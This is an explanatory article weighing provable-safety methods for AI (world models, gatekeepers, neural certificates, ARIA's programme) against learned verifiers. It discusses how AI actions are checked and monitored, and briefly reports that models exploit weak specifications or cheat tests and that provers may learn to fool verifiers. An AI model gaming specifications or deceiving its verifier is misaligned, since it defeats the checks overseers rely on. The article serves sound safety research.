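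ARIA has few results to show so far, partly because the first cybersecurity projects weren't due to start until September 2026. Its programme page features work on medicine supply chains, for which a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. These models are useful groundwork, but they don't yet demonstrate an AI system running a supply chain within proven limits.

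Physical systems remain a longer-term aim. A power grid has far too many possible states for a one-line rule like the tank's, so Ammann wants to use *neural certificates*. One kind is a neural network that computes a function of the grid's state. If the function's value falls at every step until the grid reaches a stable state, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, the grid must settle there. AI systems would train the network, and a small trusted checker would confirm that the function has this property throughout the model of the grid. As with Cole's factors, checking the answer is much easier than finding it.

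### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that the worst risks from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though companies have spent years and a great deal of money developing them.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to formally verify that each product is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says he thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

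Defenders of provable safety reply that a model can be useful without being precise. The tank's model predicts only a range that contains the temperature. For DNA, one could try to prove a narrower claim, for example that none of a virus's proteins enable it to enter a human cell. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, but that error is safer than approving a dangerous virus.

The narrower claim is more realistic, but it still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It also leaves out other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin or a virus that attacks crops. A machine that won't make anything on a list of known pathogens is even more practical, but it offers no protection against a new one.

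Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by listing what a person might do, without predicting which of those things the person will do. This could work for a robot arm that has to stop in time whichever way a nearby worker steps, because there is a limit to how fast workers move. It doesn't work for a chatbot. If a reader might respond to a message in any way, every message has some possible harmful response, so the gatekeeper would have to block every message. Narrowing the range of responses requires the knowledge of psychology that the method was supposed to do without.

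Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model that predicts the world well enough for one harmful plan to succeed may not be accurate enough for a proof of safety, which has to cover every plan. The AI system's own model may also be encoded in its parameters in a form that nobody can audit.

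### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Whether this helps depends on how easy the assumptions are to check. With the tank, the engineer replaced a question about everything a neural network might do with much easier questions about insulation, a thermometer and a heater. With a chatbot, the engineer would end up with questions about human psychology that are at least as hard as the original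 one.

Explicit assumptions also make monitoring possible. Ammann's plan includes programs that compare observations with the model while the system runs. If the tank warms faster than the model allows, such a program could turn off the heater and call an operator. This precaution is sensible because the proof may not apply, but it comes too late if the first sign of a mismatch is an explosion.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. This is a strong argument against proving things about the parameters directly, but a much weaker one against a gatekeeper, which checks each action regardless of how the network produced it. The gatekeeper does need actions that it can evaluate, though, and an email to the plant's manager is harder to evaluate than a request for six degrees of heating.

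### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification used to take a great deal of labor. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. The verified compiler CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proofs.

Critics doubted that AI would reduce the work of verification soon enough to matter. Later evidence has weakened this objection more than any of their others. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, ordinary language models could write programs with accepted proofs for 82 percent of specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27 percent in Lean. Together with EasyProver's later results on Rust programs, this shows a clear trend toward less work. But these programs are far smaller than seL4, so the results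 don't show that verifying a whole operating system is now easy.

The objection about world models mostly still holds, because a proof cannot replace measuring how fast a tank loses heat. Making proofs easier to produce helps a little, because an engineer can then work with a wider and more complicated model, or have an AI system search for bad outcomes that the specification permits. Ammann accepts that as proof becomes easier, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, and audit them carefully.

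Dalrymple sees another benefit during training. A model has more trouble cheating a trusted kernel than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true, but Tan's experiments with Dafny showed that models will exploit a weak specification instead.

Software suits the method better than physical systems do, because a world model for a program describes a programming language and a processor, both of which people designed. There is also practical evidence from HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

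Even so, proofs about code do nothing to stop many attacks. ARIA estimates in its call that 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other ways of manipulating people, or compromised suppliers. If the estimate is right, more than half of the cost would remain even if all code were perfect.

Verified software does not remove the need to make general AI systems safe, even if proofs become easier to produce. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified tools but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. Users can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a program carry out each answer.

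### Choosing the right statement

In April 2026, Miranda argued that when a formal system checks the answer, people still have to check that they asked the right question, and that this is the work they ought to do. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Miranda also thinks that a sufficiently rich formal language could express most of what people care about, perhaps even love, but that deciding what we want may be impossible to hand over to a machine.

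The warning applies even more to safety than to mathematics, because a safety statement includes the whole world model. For the tank, that is one formula and two limits, but for a power grid it could be thousands of lines, and people would have to check every one.

People may also disagree about what to ask for. A plant's owner, workers and neighbours could all fully understand the statement and still want different limits on the risk of a leak. Formal language can make the disagreement precise but can't settle it. ARIA's programme includes research on how the people affected could deliberate over such choices.

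### The case for learned verifiers

The learned-verifier program starts with outputs that provable-safety methods can't check. Its training methods, such as OpenAI's prover–verifier game, don't need a world model or formal specification. Developers measure how often the verifier accepts bad arguments, then decide whether that rate is low enough for the intended use.

Suppose the system that heats the tank requests more power, saying that a cold batch has just arrived. The operator's log notes that today's liquid boils at 80 °C, but the gatekeeper will let the temperature rise to 90 °C, and its proof will still be valid. A learned verifier that reads the log might detect the problem. It might also miss the note or accept a false explanation, so its supporters can't promise safety. They claim that a check with a known error rate is more valuable than a proof that the temperature stays within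 the wrong limit.

Learned verifiers are judged by testing, as are many other things people depend on. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, because nobody can prove from the laws of chemistry that a drug is safe. Doctors use tests that sometimes give the wrong result, provided they know roughly how often. Learned verifiers can also work with the AI systems that companies already sell.

Measured failure rates are reliable only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, though the 3/n rule supports only about three in a million with 95 percent confidence. They also point out that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them. The problem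 is worse for a learned verifier, because the prover it checks may be learning to produce outputs the verifier will accept.

Measurement is also impractical for rare disasters, because under the 3/n rule developers would need to observe millions of representative decisions without a disaster. They could use simulations, but then they would need evidence that the simulator matches the world, as the engineer does for the tank.

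### The two programs side by side

| | Provable safety | Learned verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | A system or its actions, within a formal world model | An answer, plan or explanation, usually in ordinary language |
| Meaning of acceptance | The specification holds in every case the model covers, or with a stated probability | The verifier approved, and its approvals had a known error rate in tests |
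| What users must trust | The world model, specification, proof checker, sensors and hardware | The test labels, and the similarity of new cases to the tested ones |
| Where the human effort goes | Writing and auditing the model and the specification | Labelling answers, and testing again whenever the prover changes |
| How failure shows itself | Observations that the model rules out, or harm that the specification permits | Often not at all, until experts recheck approved answers or harm occurs |
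| What would raise confidence | Long use in which observations stay within the model, and failed attacks by independent teams | Few false acceptances on fresh answers from provers trained to fool the verifier |

An engineer can use both for the tank. The learned verifier reads the operator's log each morning and may lower the temperature limit, but it cannot raise the limit above 90, so the proof that the tank stays at or below 90 still holds within the model. If the verifier wrongly lowers the limit, the plant loses some production. If it misses the note about the boiling point, the liquid may boil, but the plant would run the same risk without the verifier.
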